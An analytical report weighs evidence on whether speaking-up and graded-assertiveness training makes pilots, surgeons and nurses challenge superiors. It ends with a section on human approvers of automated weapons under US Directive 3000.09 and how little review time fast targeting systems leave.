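Hughes and colleagues also found that courses with feedback were less effective than courses without it, but the courses differed in many other ways. Instructors may have included feedback when the skills were harder to learn, for instance, or researchers may have tested those courses more strictly. The direct comparison by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues, though small, is more relevant to deciding whether to pay for debriefing after role-play, and it favoured practice with feedback.

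## Looking for effects in real cockpits and hospitals

If training in speaking up lasts, juniors should also challenge their superiors at work, when no instructor is watching and the superior isn't an actor. Airlines guard their data on ordinary flights and near misses, so outsiders studying what real crews say rely mostly on the transcripts of cockpit recordings that investigators may publish after crashes.

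### What crews said before accidents

For *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), Noort, Reader and Gillespie collected 172 of these transcripts, from accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people. Research assistants went through 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked every turn in which the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern. They then read the next three turns to see how the others responded. Immediate action scored 2, verbal agreement 1, no response 0 and disagreement −1.

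Somebody spoke up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents. One of the two was Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb. On average, about 14 percent of a crew's speaking turns raised a hazard. Noort and colleagues conclude that we can't assume accidents happen because nobody spoke up, and that training should focus on making superiors listen.

The result is weaker evidence about challenges than it seems, because the count includes captains as well as juniors, and hints as well as objections. One of the hints was "Lot of birds here," which the co-pilot of a US Air Force plane said shortly before a bird strike that killed 24 people. An exchange from Flight 173, which is also in the sample, serves as an example of a concern that led to immediate action. The first officer said, "We can't make anything," meaning that no airport was within reach, and the captain told him to declare an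 emergency. By then the engines were failing, and the first officer was not objecting to anything.

Noort and colleagues contrast their near-universal figure with earlier research in which people voiced only about 44 percent of their concerns. But the earlier figure is a share of concerns, and theirs is a share of accidents in which anyone voiced at least one. Suppose a crew has eight separate concerns during a flight and voices each with a probability of 44 percent. The chance of voicing at least one is

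1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99,

which would be about 170 accidents in 172. Crews could therefore have kept most of their worries to themselves and produced the same result. The result is therefore compatible with the many unchallenged errors in the NTSB's review.

Crews mostly responded well to the concerns they did hear. The average score was 0.89, close to verbal agreement. In 33 accidents the crew repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. In 82, almost half of the total, people spoke up and the crew listened well throughout, but the accident still happened. Some warnings came too late, and others concerned problems the crew couldn't fix, as on SAS 751, whose engines had sucked in ice from the wings.

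A firmer script might have helped on Kalitta 808, where the flight engineer twice warned that the aircraft was losing speed. The rest of the crew was busy looking for a light near the runway. The captain replied, "Where's the strobe?", and the aircraft stalled. On Aeroflot 9981, the co-pilot did plainly challenge the captain by asking to go around, but the captain asked why and agreed too late.

### What changed after CRM spread

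Noort and colleagues took 1981 as the start of CRM, although airlines adopted it at different times. They expected crews to speak up more after that date, but the share of speaking turns about hazards fell. They suggest that superiors may have become better listeners, so juniors had less need to repeat themselves. CRM may also have prevented the accidents in which speaking up would have worked, which would have kept those flights out of the sample. Either explanation could be right, but a rise would also have counted in favour of CRM, so these transcripts could hardly have shown that the training failed.

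Warnings may also have fallen as a share of the transcript because investigators published more of the routine talk before accidents, not because crews behaved differently. Five warnings make up 25 percent of a transcript with 20 turns but 2.5 percent of one with 200.

The evidence that listening improved is weaker than the article suggests. Noort and colleagues report that responses became more favourable after 1981, with a p-value below 0.001, but the F value they print, 1.685 with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.2. They also report that crews listened to juniors less than to captains, with a p-value of 0.002, but the printed figures give about 0.25. The mistake may be only in the degrees of freedom, which other researchers could check because the coded transcripts are available. For now, a buyer shouldn't treat either finding as established.

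Both trends were stronger at airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept unequal power. Juniors were about 1.5 times less likely to raise a hazard for every 50 points higher their airline's country scored on a power-distance index. The countries' scores ranged from 11 to 104. Noort and colleagues infer that airlines need to adapt CRM to more hierarchical countries. This advice is sensible, but the study had no data on which crews had taken a course or what it had taught them.

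Incidents that vary in severity allow a better comparison than crashes alone. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, analysed 412 incidents and found that listening to concerns helped teams recover their understanding of the situation, which made the incidents less severe. Challenges are therefore more useful to an organisation when superiors respond to them. This doesn't show whether training produces more challenges.

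### What crew members remember

Cockpit recordings can't capture warnings that crew members never give. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland flight 92, and the captain shut down the right engine by mistake. Cabin crew could see fire in the left engine but never told the pilots. The aircraft crashed on a motorway, killing 47 people. As Grote recounts in a chapter of *How Could This Happen?* (2018), the surviving purser, who led the cabin crew, later said they had not wanted to undermine the pilots' authority.

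Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who reported staying silent on half of the occasions when they could have spoken up. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that summarises the study, gives each rank's average on a scale from 0 (never spoke up) to 100 (always did). Weighted by group size, those averages come to 52, which fits the published overall figure.

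The crew members also recalled one occasion when they had felt they should speak up about safety but had not, and picked one or more reasons from a list of ten. The table gives the six reasons with the most informative differences between ranks.

| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 261 | 334 | 307 | 849 |
| How often they spoke up (0–100) | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
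| Feared damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Thought it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Feared a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Feared punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Saw a conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Status differences | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |

First officers, whom assertiveness training was first meant to help, said they spoke up on less than a third of occasions. This is compatible with the accident transcripts, because a first officer with a 31 percent chance of voicing each of eight concerns, in the sense used above, has a 95 percent chance of voicing at least one.

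Their reasons suggest that a script would help some of them more than others. A polite first step may reassure someone who fears spoiling a relationship, and a fixed next step may help someone who expects the first remark to achieve nothing. A script offers less to a flight attendant who expects punishment. Barshi and Bienefeld, in another chapter of the same book, quote a flight attendant who had learned the lesson: "Of course I know I should always say something." The attendant said that colleagues either didn't want to hear it or laughed, and "I've given up."

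These figures are self-reports, and people may be more likely to remember a silence they regret than a routine correction. Captains' high score is also hard to compare with the others, since a captain has no superior on board. More importantly, the survey had no untrained group. HuffPost reports that the airline's safety training was well above the industry's usual standard, so an average of 31 could mean that good training had failed, or that first officers would have scored much lower without it. After Bienefeld and Grote allowed for rank, longer-serving staff did not speak up more often than others, which gives little reason to think that the effects of refresher courses build up over the years.

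According to The Guardian, more than half of the aircrew who answered a newer survey by Ghent University felt unable to modify management's instructions on safety grounds, whereas 82 percent of pilots had felt able to in 2014. The change is worrying if the two groups are comparable. But refusing a manager's instruction is different from correcting a captain in flight, and someone can get better at correcting captains while getting worse at refusing managers.

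*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* cites a study in which 74 to 78 percent of trainee and senior doctors recalled an incident where a trainee had spoken up to prevent harm to a patient. Accident files leave out most such cases. The figure shows that trainees' challenges can work, but it doesn't measure how often trainees make them, because a doctor who remembers one success could also have been present many times when a trainee stayed silent.

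### Surgical teams in US veterans' hospitals

The strongest evidence that team training saves lives comes from US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had joined a training programme with 34 that had not yet joined. The data covered 182,409 operations over three years.

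Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Among other things, they learned to challenge one another about safety risks. Each hospital also had to introduce checklist-guided briefings before every operation and debriefings afterwards. Four coaching calls followed over the next year.

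| | Trained hospitals | Hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start, adjusted for risk | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 at the end, adjusted for risk | 14 | 14 |
| Fall in observed death rate | 18% | 7% |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio of later to earlier deaths | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.80 to 1.06 |

The death rate includes anyone who died within 30 days of the operation. If the untrained hospitals show what would have happened without the programme, it prevented about two deaths per 1,000 operations. Hospitals contributed an average of about 850 operations a year to the data, so the programme would have prevented fewer than two deaths a year per hospital, and well over a hundred a year across the 74.

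A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't prove that the groups differ. Dividing the trained hospitals' ratio, 0.82, by the untrained hospitals' ratio, 0.93, gives 0.88, an extra fall of 12 percent. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published intervals, runs from roughly 25 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more. Neily and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing hospitals with similar starting death rates, size and complexity. The decline was about 50 percent greater in the trained hospitals, with an interval from 10 to 107 percent. If deaths fell by 10 percent without training, for example, a decline 50 percent greater would be 15 percent, not a halving of deaths.

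The hospitals weren't randomly assigned to training. Regional directors said when they wanted it based on how ready their hospitals were, and hospitals that are ready for change may improve without a course. The trained group also started with a higher death rate, and an unusually high rate tends to fall by itself. Matching hospitals on their starting rates helps with the second problem but doesn't account for readiness.

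The comparison years also differ, because Neily and colleagues followed all the untrained hospitals from 2006 to 2007, but 32 of the 74 trained ones from 2007 to 2008. Any improvement that reached every veterans' hospital in 2008 would therefore make the training look more effective than it was. Hospitals further into the programme had fewer deaths, by 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each extra quarter. This would be expected if the training worked, but these hospitals also had more time to benefit from any other improvements.

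A later analysis of the same programme, *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011), found that surgical complications also fell. That makes a real benefit to patients more plausible, but the result isn't an independent test, because any advantage the trained hospitals already had could have reduced both deaths and complications.

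### Which part of the programme worked?

Neily and colleagues did not count challenges. They believe the briefings were a key part of the programme because they gave teams a last chance to correct problems before the first cut. Staff described discovering in briefings that a patient was on blood thinners or needed clearance from a heart specialist, or that an operation required extra equipment or implants. A nurse who mentions a missing implant when the team reaches that item on the checklist may well save a life, but she doesn't have to tell a surgeon that he is wrong.

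Emergency departments provide an earlier example of the same difficulty. In *Error reduction and performance improvement in the emergency department through formal teamwork training*, Morey, Simon and colleagues (2002) evaluated MedTeams, a course based on CRM, in nine hospitals. Between May 1998 and March 1999, six emergency departments took the course and three agreed to wait, according to Brown University Health. The researchers assessed the departments once before the training and twice after it and, as the title indicates, reported fewer errors and better performance.

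The trained group contained 684 doctors, nurses and technicians, but whole departments took the course, and colleagues share managers, patients and habits. The comparison is therefore closer to six departments against three than to hundreds of independent people. Morey and colleagues also tested more than a course, because the trained departments reorganised their staff into teams with formal structures and procedures. Errors could have fallen because staff spoke up, or because each patient now had a team that knew who was responsible for what.

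An invented example shows why it is so hard to separate the effects of measures introduced together. Suppose a hospital has 17 deaths per 1,000 operations before it introduces briefings and a lesson in speaking up, and 14 afterwards. All three rows below fit those results.

| What is really happening | Neither | Briefings only | Lesson only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the briefings help | 17 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
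| Only the lesson helps | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Each helps only with the other | 17 | 17 | 17 | 14 |

Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they compare only "neither" with "both". A hospital that bought the lesson alone would waste its money in both the first and third cases, although in the third the lesson is essential to the full programme's success. The third case is quite plausible, because a surgeon who opens a briefing by asking for concerns makes it easier to use a script later.

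Isolating the effect of graded assertiveness training would require a trial in which all the hospitals use briefings and checklists and a randomly chosen half also teach graded assertiveness. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 14 to 12 deaths per 1,000 operations, researchers would need about 50,000 operations in each group, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. A system as large as the veterans' hospitals could manage that. Smaller systems would do better to have observers count challenges, which are much more common than deaths.

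### Why falling accident rates don't settle it

Airlines have taught CRM for decades, and some people credit it with making flying safer. *Speaking Up?*, for example, quotes a claim that South Korean airlines once crashed unusually often, but that their crash rate fell to about that of airlines from less hierarchical countries after they changed their CRM training. Even if the timing is right, this doesn't show that the training made the difference, because other things changed too.

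Over the same decades, manufacturers built more reliable engines and aircraft. Airlines installed systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft, and displays that show their position more clearly. They also tightened their procedures, for example by setting limits beyond which a pilot must abandon an approach. Each of these changes can prevent a crash even if the first officer says nothing.

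Suppose captains make 100 dangerous errors per million flights, and first officers challenge half of them, always successfully. If one in ten of the unchallenged errors causes a crash, there are five crashes per million flights. If a new warning system then lets captains recover from most of their own mistakes, so that only one in 50 unchallenged errors causes a crash, the rate falls 80 percent, to one per million, even though first officers stay silent as often as before.

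The technology can also change how juniors behave. On the First Air flight that crashed at Resolute Bay, the first officer told the captain to go around just after an automatic warning sounded. A first officer who can point to an alarm doesn't have to set his own judgement against the captain's. If challenges became more common after airlines installed such alarms, some of the increase would be due to the equipment.

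Comparing airlines that adopted CRM at different times would control for changes that affected all of them, but each airline has too few crashes for a reliable comparison. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one crash per million flights would average five crashes a decade. If the training halved the risk, the average would fall to 2.5, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

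An airline can learn more from the flights that land safely. It can use flight data to identify approaches that went outside the limits, and trained observers on ordinary flights can record who called for a go-around and what the captain did next. If the airline trains its first officers in batches, in random order, it can compare those who have taken the course with those still waiting, who fly the same aircraft with the same alarms.

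## What superiors and organisations do to a trained junior's willingness

A first officer who has taken the course may correct one captain but say nothing to another. Most trials of training can't explain this, because they try to keep the superior's behaviour the same for every trainee. A few researchers have instead prepared all the juniors alike and varied how the superior treats them.

### Encouraging and discouraging seniors

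Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, used a simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it in keyhole surgery. Each student then helped a senior surgeon with a simulated removal of a fallopian tube. The surgeon made remarks such as "Your opinion is important" to 28 students, chosen at random, and remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time" to the other 27. Later in the operation, the surgeon told every student to cut without burning.

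Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. Twenty-three of the 28 encouraged students did so (82 percent), compared with eight of the 27 discouraged ones (30 percent). The difference is 53 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 75. Even a 30-point difference would be a good result for a training course, and the surgeon produced this one with only a few sentences.

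Every student worked with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them, so the experiment can't show how much the encouragement helped and how much the discouragement hurt. The error was also unusually easy to catch because it broke a rule the students had just practised. And since they were doing the cutting, they could prevent the mistake by keeping still, which is easier than interrupting a surgeon who is operating.

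*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) found a smaller difference among 34 anaesthesia trainees. In a simulated airway emergency, an actor played a consultant who was either strict or open and inclusive. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions, which gave each trainee four chances to object. The median of trainees' highest scores on the six-point advocacy-inquiry scale was 3.5 with the inclusive consultant and 3.0 with the strict one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.06).

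The trial was too small to rule out an inclusive manner as a remedy, although AHRQ's summary takes the result to mean that hospitals need other remedies. With 17 people in each group, it would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With the strict consultant, a quarter of the trainees in *Power and conflict* scored 2.2 or less, which is barely more than a hint, and at least one said nothing at any of the four opportunities. With the inclusive consultant, nobody scored below 2.5. An inclusive manner may therefore help the quietest trainees to say something, but few people objected firmly even to the inclusive consultant. In both groups, the typical trainee's best effort was little more than a polite question.

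In Sydor, Bould and Naik's *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013), most anaesthesia trainees obeyed an order to give blood to a patient who had refused it. Even when the researchers had set up a team without a steep hierarchy, most trainees did not question the order.

The encouraging surgeon told the students that he wanted their opinion, which is more specific than being pleasant. That may be why his conduct made such a difference, though the simpler error probably helped too. Pleasantness alone can even deter people from speaking up. Barlow, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, cite a study by Vauk, Seelandt and others in which people found it harder to speak up to a civil colleague than to an uncivil one. Vauk and colleagues thought that people might fear spoiling a good relationship,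 or that rudeness might make them angry enough to speak.

### Whether pilots use what they have learned

Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Brannick (2001), in *To transfer or not to transfer?*, tested 80 pilots in a flight simulator after assertiveness training. They told some pilots which skill they were assessing and that the other crew members were actors, so these pilots could perform at their best. The rest knew neither and behaved more as they normally would. The researchers also varied how much support the team leader showed in a preflight briefing.

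The gap between pilots' best and normal performance depended on the leader's support. Among pilots who didn't know what the test was for, support affected the team's climate, meaning how welcome they felt to speak, and this affected how they performed. A captain's briefing can therefore affect whether a first officer uses a skill learned in training.

Simulator scores matched a measure of how much pilots used the skill in the cockpit, but only among pilots who did not know what the test was for. A good score in an announced exercise shows that a junior can challenge a superior, but it is weak evidence that he will do so at work. This is a problem for trials like Pian-Smith's, in which trainees expected opportunities to speak up.

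A survey that finds a welcoming climate may partly reflect who answered it, because pilots who were more assertive by nature saw their team as more supportive. Climate also predicted behaviour better among pilots who tend to believe that outside forces control what happens to them, so a poor climate may silence some trained juniors while barely affecting others.

Similar things happen with other kinds of training. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) reviewed why employees so often fail to use at work what they learned on a course. The factors that mattered most consistently included the trainee's ability and motivation and how realistic the course was, as well as the climate, support and follow-up the trainee finds on returning to work.

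### Superiors who miss or dismiss a challenge

In January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo aircraft was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icy conditions when its flaps failed to extend properly. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer asked the captain whether she should go around, and he dismissed the idea. He later took the controls. She was still worried but did not ask again, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. Both pilots survived. She told investigators that her question had been a way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to go around.

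The captain had almost 14,000 flying hours, and colleagues called him a "guru". The junior pilot had about 2,100 hours and assumed that he had a good reason to continue, although he had not discussed any plan with her. If he had been in the habit of explaining his decisions, he would at least have had to find a reason for continuing.

Superiors may not realise how hard they are to contradict. Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, asked 13 obstetricians at an Ontario hospital to make deliberate mistakes during a simulated birth, while their colleagues thought they were ordinary participants. The obstetricians responded late to a call for help, misjudged the baby's position, skipped safety steps before a forceps delivery, asked for a drug that is unsafe for people with asthma, and left in the middle of the crisis. They had been told to act as if they were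 having a bad night, but not to bully anyone.

The obstetricians expected objections, but the teams often went along with them. One obstetrician was struck by "how easy it is to railroad people" into doing things they are uncomfortable with. Many had considered themselves approachable because they weren't rude, but their colleagues found it easier to question doctors who also spent time on the ward, explained their reasoning aloud and discussed their own missteps afterwards. One trainee had seen the obstetrician on call driving back into the hospital car park and said he was not someone they would feel comfortable contacting.

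Pack and colleagues did not count how many of the mistakes went unchallenged or compare these obstetricians with others who behaved differently. The exercise is good evidence that senior doctors can misjudge how approachable they are. Staff believe that thinking aloud and being present would help, but it is still unknown whether either produces more challenges.

*The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (Taylor, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly different account of the same simulations, in which few people had objected directly but many had hinted. Staff described similar tactics in real births, such as remarking that the baby's heart rate had been at 60 for three minutes, or getting the equipment for a caesarean ready. The obstetricians learned only in the debriefings that their colleagues had meant the hints as challenges. They then said they preferred hints, largely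 because a woman in labour is awake and can hear her doctors disagree. One obstetrician said that good senior nurses teach the technique.

Taylor and colleagues suggest teaching senior doctors to recognise hints, since juniors already use them so much. This would be a useful addition to teaching juniors to be direct, but it can't replace that training, because the obstetricians in their study knew exactly which mistakes they were making and still did not recognise the hints as objections. A tired doctor who has made a real mistake is less likely to work out what a hint refers to. However, the researchers may have slightly overstated how indirect the juniors were, because they counted a challenge as direct only if it used advocacy with inquiry.

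Barlow and colleagues asked clinicians what got in the way when a junior raised a concern with them. In 22 simulations at an Australian health service, an actor playing a junior nurse told a team of clinicians that an elderly patient was about to go home after a fall, with no support arranged. She was polite and wordy in half of the simulations and abrupt in the other half. In both versions, the team had to work out what she wanted. If they asked, she used the organisation's safety phrase, "I'm concerned."

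The 138 clinicians mentioned 261 obstacles in the debriefings. A hundred of these, or 38 percent, concerned the listeners. Most commonly, they listened for a task to do instead of for what was worrying Mary. One nurse was so intent on discharging the patient that Mary had to repeat herself three times before the nurse took it in. Other clinicians did not know how to reply, and some took her politeness to mean that the problem was not serious. They also wanted her to propose a solution, which CUS does not require.

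These are counts of what people mentioned, so they don't show which obstacle did the most harm. Most of the listeners were nurses or midwives, and Mary was a junior nurse, so the exercise is better evidence of how busy colleagues listen than of how consultants respond to a threat to their authority. Rank also affected how staff heard doctors. Nurses and allied health staff said they heard an order when a doctor raised a concern, so a senior doctor who wants a discussion has to ask for one.

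A junior who asks for the superior's view may also start a discussion without getting the superior to act. Lemke, Burtscher and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of form and function of speaking up in anaesthesia*, observed real anaesthesia teams. As Barlow and colleagues describe the results, teammates responded with brief approval, discussion, rejection or gestures such as rolling their eyes. Advocacy with inquiry led to more discussion, but it also made teammates less likely to act on the suggestion.

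### Retaliation and futility

In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight trainee obstetricians in Ottawa after an exercise in which the heart trace showed that a baby needed an urgent caesarean and the supervising doctor refused to act. Although a more senior trainee they knew played the supervisor, they still felt the difference in rank, and one said that speaking up could "affect my ability to get a job". Some reported the facts and felt they had done their duty, because the decision was now the supervisor's. Others told themselves that a short delay would not matter. Those who pushed hardest talked about the patient as their own responsibility, and some looked for a nurse or another doctor to back them up.

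The first of these reactions is a risk when teaching a graded script. A trainee who probes, alerts and gets no response can feel he has done his duty, even though the script requires him to go further.

Trainees elsewhere also appear to consider whom they would be criticising. Murphy, in *To err is human. To speak up?*, reports on a study in which trainee doctors were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior doctor than by a nurse or a fellow trainee. Pian-Smith's simulated operations showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because criticising a senior doctor for being rude or distracted is more personal, and so more dangerous, than pointing out a technical mistake.

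Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that fear of retaliation can be realistic. *An identity threat perspective* found that managers who feel threatened when employees challenge them are prone to abusive supervision, even if the challenge would benefit the organisation. Managers with traditional views of rank were more likely to feel threatened. *Et tu Brute?* (Bayhan Karapinar, Tayfur Ekmekci and colleagues, 2024), which studied abuse from the subordinates' side, reported that it keeps people quiet. If both findings hold in cockpits and hospitals, a junior who uses the script on a superior who feels threatened by it may be punished and not use it again.

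Other juniors stay silent because they expect to be ignored. Many of the airline crew members surveyed by Bienefeld and Grote gave this reason. Barlow and colleagues cite research on British nurses who felt during the COVID-19 pandemic that speaking up was futile because their managers' responses were "deaf" or hostile. They also cite a study in which clinicians were more likely to speak up if their earlier concerns had been well received and someone had thanked them.

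Fear and futility reinforce each other. Let p be the chance, as the junior sees it, that the superior will act on a challenge. Let b be how much the junior cares about preventing the harm, and c what he expects to suffer for speaking. On this rough account, he speaks if

p × b > c.

If a junior thinks there is one chance in ten that the captain will listen, he has to care more than ten times as much about the harm he could prevent as about what speaking up could do to him. Few people calculate like this in an emergency, but the comparison shows where a script can help. A script makes speaking up less awkward, so the junior has less to lose, and a clear request may make the captain more likely to listen. It does nothing about a bad reference six months later, and it can't help a junior who is certain that nobody will listen.

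### Does the training burden the wrong people?

Pack and colleagues object that courses in speaking up ask the people with the least power to take the risk. These juniors' fears are often justified, and a course that treats silence as a lack of courage or skill does not address their cause. The training can also shift blame to the junior. After an accident, a hospital can point out that the nurse had learned CUS and did not use it, without asking why she was afraid of the surgeon. Long, Jowsey and colleagues, in *The flip side of speaking up*, add that only the person in charge can change course, so senior staff share the responsibility for responding well.

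This argues strongly against training only juniors, but less strongly against training them at all, because an organisation will never reform every superior. Some will be too proud to change, and even a good captain may stop listening under stress, as the one on the First Air flight did. Juniors still need to know what to say to these superiors. The 2017 trial by Friedman and colleagues suggests that specific teaching helps. Most of the trained students in Alberta persisted even when Dr. Anderson rebuffed them, though the Alberta trial had no untrained group for comparison.

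A script can help with inattentive superiors as well as hostile ones. The nurse who needed to hear Mary's worry three times was busy, not defending her authority, and repetition got her attention. She also said that the words "I'm concerned" made her take the problem more seriously. A phrase like this works better if the superior has learned what it means, which is a reason to train juniors and superiors together.

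The experiments don't show whether training helps more under encouraging superiors or discouraging ones. Under the encouraging surgeon, 82 percent of students spoke up without a course, so training could add little. Under the discouraging surgeon, training had far more room to help, but students also had more reason to stay silent. To find out, researchers would have to randomize both the training and the superior's conduct in the same experiment.

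### Comparing the costs and effects

Under the bell-curve model used earlier for nurses, the rise from 30 to 82 percent is roughly comparable to a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, while the pooled effect of training nurses to speak up is 0.58. The surgeon's conduct therefore seems to matter more than the course, though no course for surgeons would make every discouraging surgeon encouraging.

Suppose that one surgeon in five behaves like the discouraging one and the rest like the encouraging one. Students would then speak up about 72 percent of the time. If a course reformed half of the discouraging surgeons, the figure would rise by

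0.1 × 53 ≈ 5 percentage points.

That is much less than the 23 points estimated for training nurses, though the two figures come from very different exercises. A hospital where most surgeons discourage questions would gain more from reforming those surgeons. So a hospital should find out how its seniors behave before deciding where to spend most of its money.

The time needed varies just as widely. Pack and colleagues' simulations took one obstetrician and two colleagues at a time, so a department with 30 obstetricians would need 30 sessions. Barlow and colleagues included about six clinicians in each simulation, and the debriefings averaged less than 15 minutes. Neither group measured whether the participants later behaved differently at work. The encouraging surgeon's remarks took seconds, and a hospital could add a similar invitation to the briefing before every operation. Of the measures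 with experimental support, this takes the least time, so it is the obvious one to try first.

### What to add to the course

Seniors need practice too, and after the Lubbock crash the NTSB called for role-play that would also teach captains to support an assertive first officer. A captain could practise inviting objections in the briefing, then treating "Should I go around?" as a request and answering it with an action or a reason. Some seniors should also make planted errors in front of their own teams, as the Ontario obstetricians did, because a senior who has watched the team stay silent will find it hard to keep believing that everyone would speak up. The organisers should explain the deception immediately afterwards, and nobody should use the results to grade the juniors.

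After a 1996 crash in Houston, the NTSB wanted the FAA to require airlines to tell their pilots that appropriate questioning would have no negative repercussions. The FAA put the principle into an advisory circular but did not issue the bulletin the NTSB expected, and the NTSB classed the response as unacceptable. Thirteen years after the circular, the NTSB was still investigating accidents in which one pilot had not questioned another.

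The word "appropriate" is a weakness, because a junior can't be sure in advance that a superior will consider the challenge appropriate. Protection should cover objections made in good faith that turn out to be wrong. It should also cover retaliation that is easy to hide. If trainees fear for their evaluations and jobs, someone other than the superior they challenged should write the next evaluation, and the organisation should check later whether people who object get worse rosters or fewer promotions. Leaders may also need to convince trainees that they want to hear about problems. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, 36 percent of anaesthesia trainees agreed that their leaders encouraged them to report incidents they saw, and 32 percent disagreed.

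Juniors also need to see that challenges work. Most successful ones go unnoticed outside the cockpit, because the captain goes around and the aircraft lands safely. An airline could publish a short monthly account of what first officers objected to and what their captains did, without naming anyone. It should include cases where the captain was right and explained why, since juniors who read only about challenges that proved correct may conclude that they need to be certain before they speak. Managers should not set a target for the number of challenges, because crews can meet it by recording trivial corrections. A low number is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that captains make few mistakes or that first officers have stopped mentioning them. Observers on ordinary flights can help distinguish the two.

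## Whether training would make approvers veto automated force

An approver is a person who must consent before an automated system uses force, and a veto is a refusal that stops the system from using it. Approvers are formally in a stronger position than first officers, because an approver only has to withhold consent, while a first officer has to persuade the captain or take the controls. But approvers usually work for the commander who wants the strike, and they may be as reluctant as first officers to contradict a superior. Graded assertiveness training can therefore look like a cheap way to make human approval more than a formality.

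### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the main US rules. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may fire. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise this judgment.

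How often a weapon needs a person's approval depends on its type. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though software may find, identify and rank the candidates. One selection can cover a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security, a law and policy site, roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with "human-in-the-loop" and supervised ones with "human-on-the-loop".

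Only semi-autonomous weapons have an approver in the sense used here. If the approver hesitates, the weapon does not fire. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon is more like a first officer watching a captain fly an approach, because the attack continues unless the supervisor interrupts it.

The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour. It doesn't list the evidence an approver must see or provide a procedure for refusing. It mainly guards against "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or causes unacceptable collateral damage. This focus gives little help to an approver who objects to a target the commander chose deliberately.

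The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it's also unclear how far it covers software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The 2023 wording may not last. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until about September 3, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Course designers should therefore check which version is in force. The memorandum also ordered a training curriculum on the use, capabilities and limitations of AI systems. Such lessons might help approvers recognise errors, but the memorandum does not mention teaching anyone to refuse. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego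 (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more specific rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would require systems to include ways to intervene or stop an attack, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. These measures would make a veto easier to carry out and study later, but they would not oblige a commander to accept one.

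### How much time approvers get

Publicly available figures on speed mostly describe the whole targeting process, not the time one person spends on each approval. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) collects several. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data, to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, a job that once took hours or days.

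Some of the time saved must have come from faster searching and messaging, which does the approver no harm. But a hundredfold cut leaves little time for careful review. A target that used to take ten hours from start to finish would now take six minutes, so the final check must have become shorter unless it already took six minutes or less.

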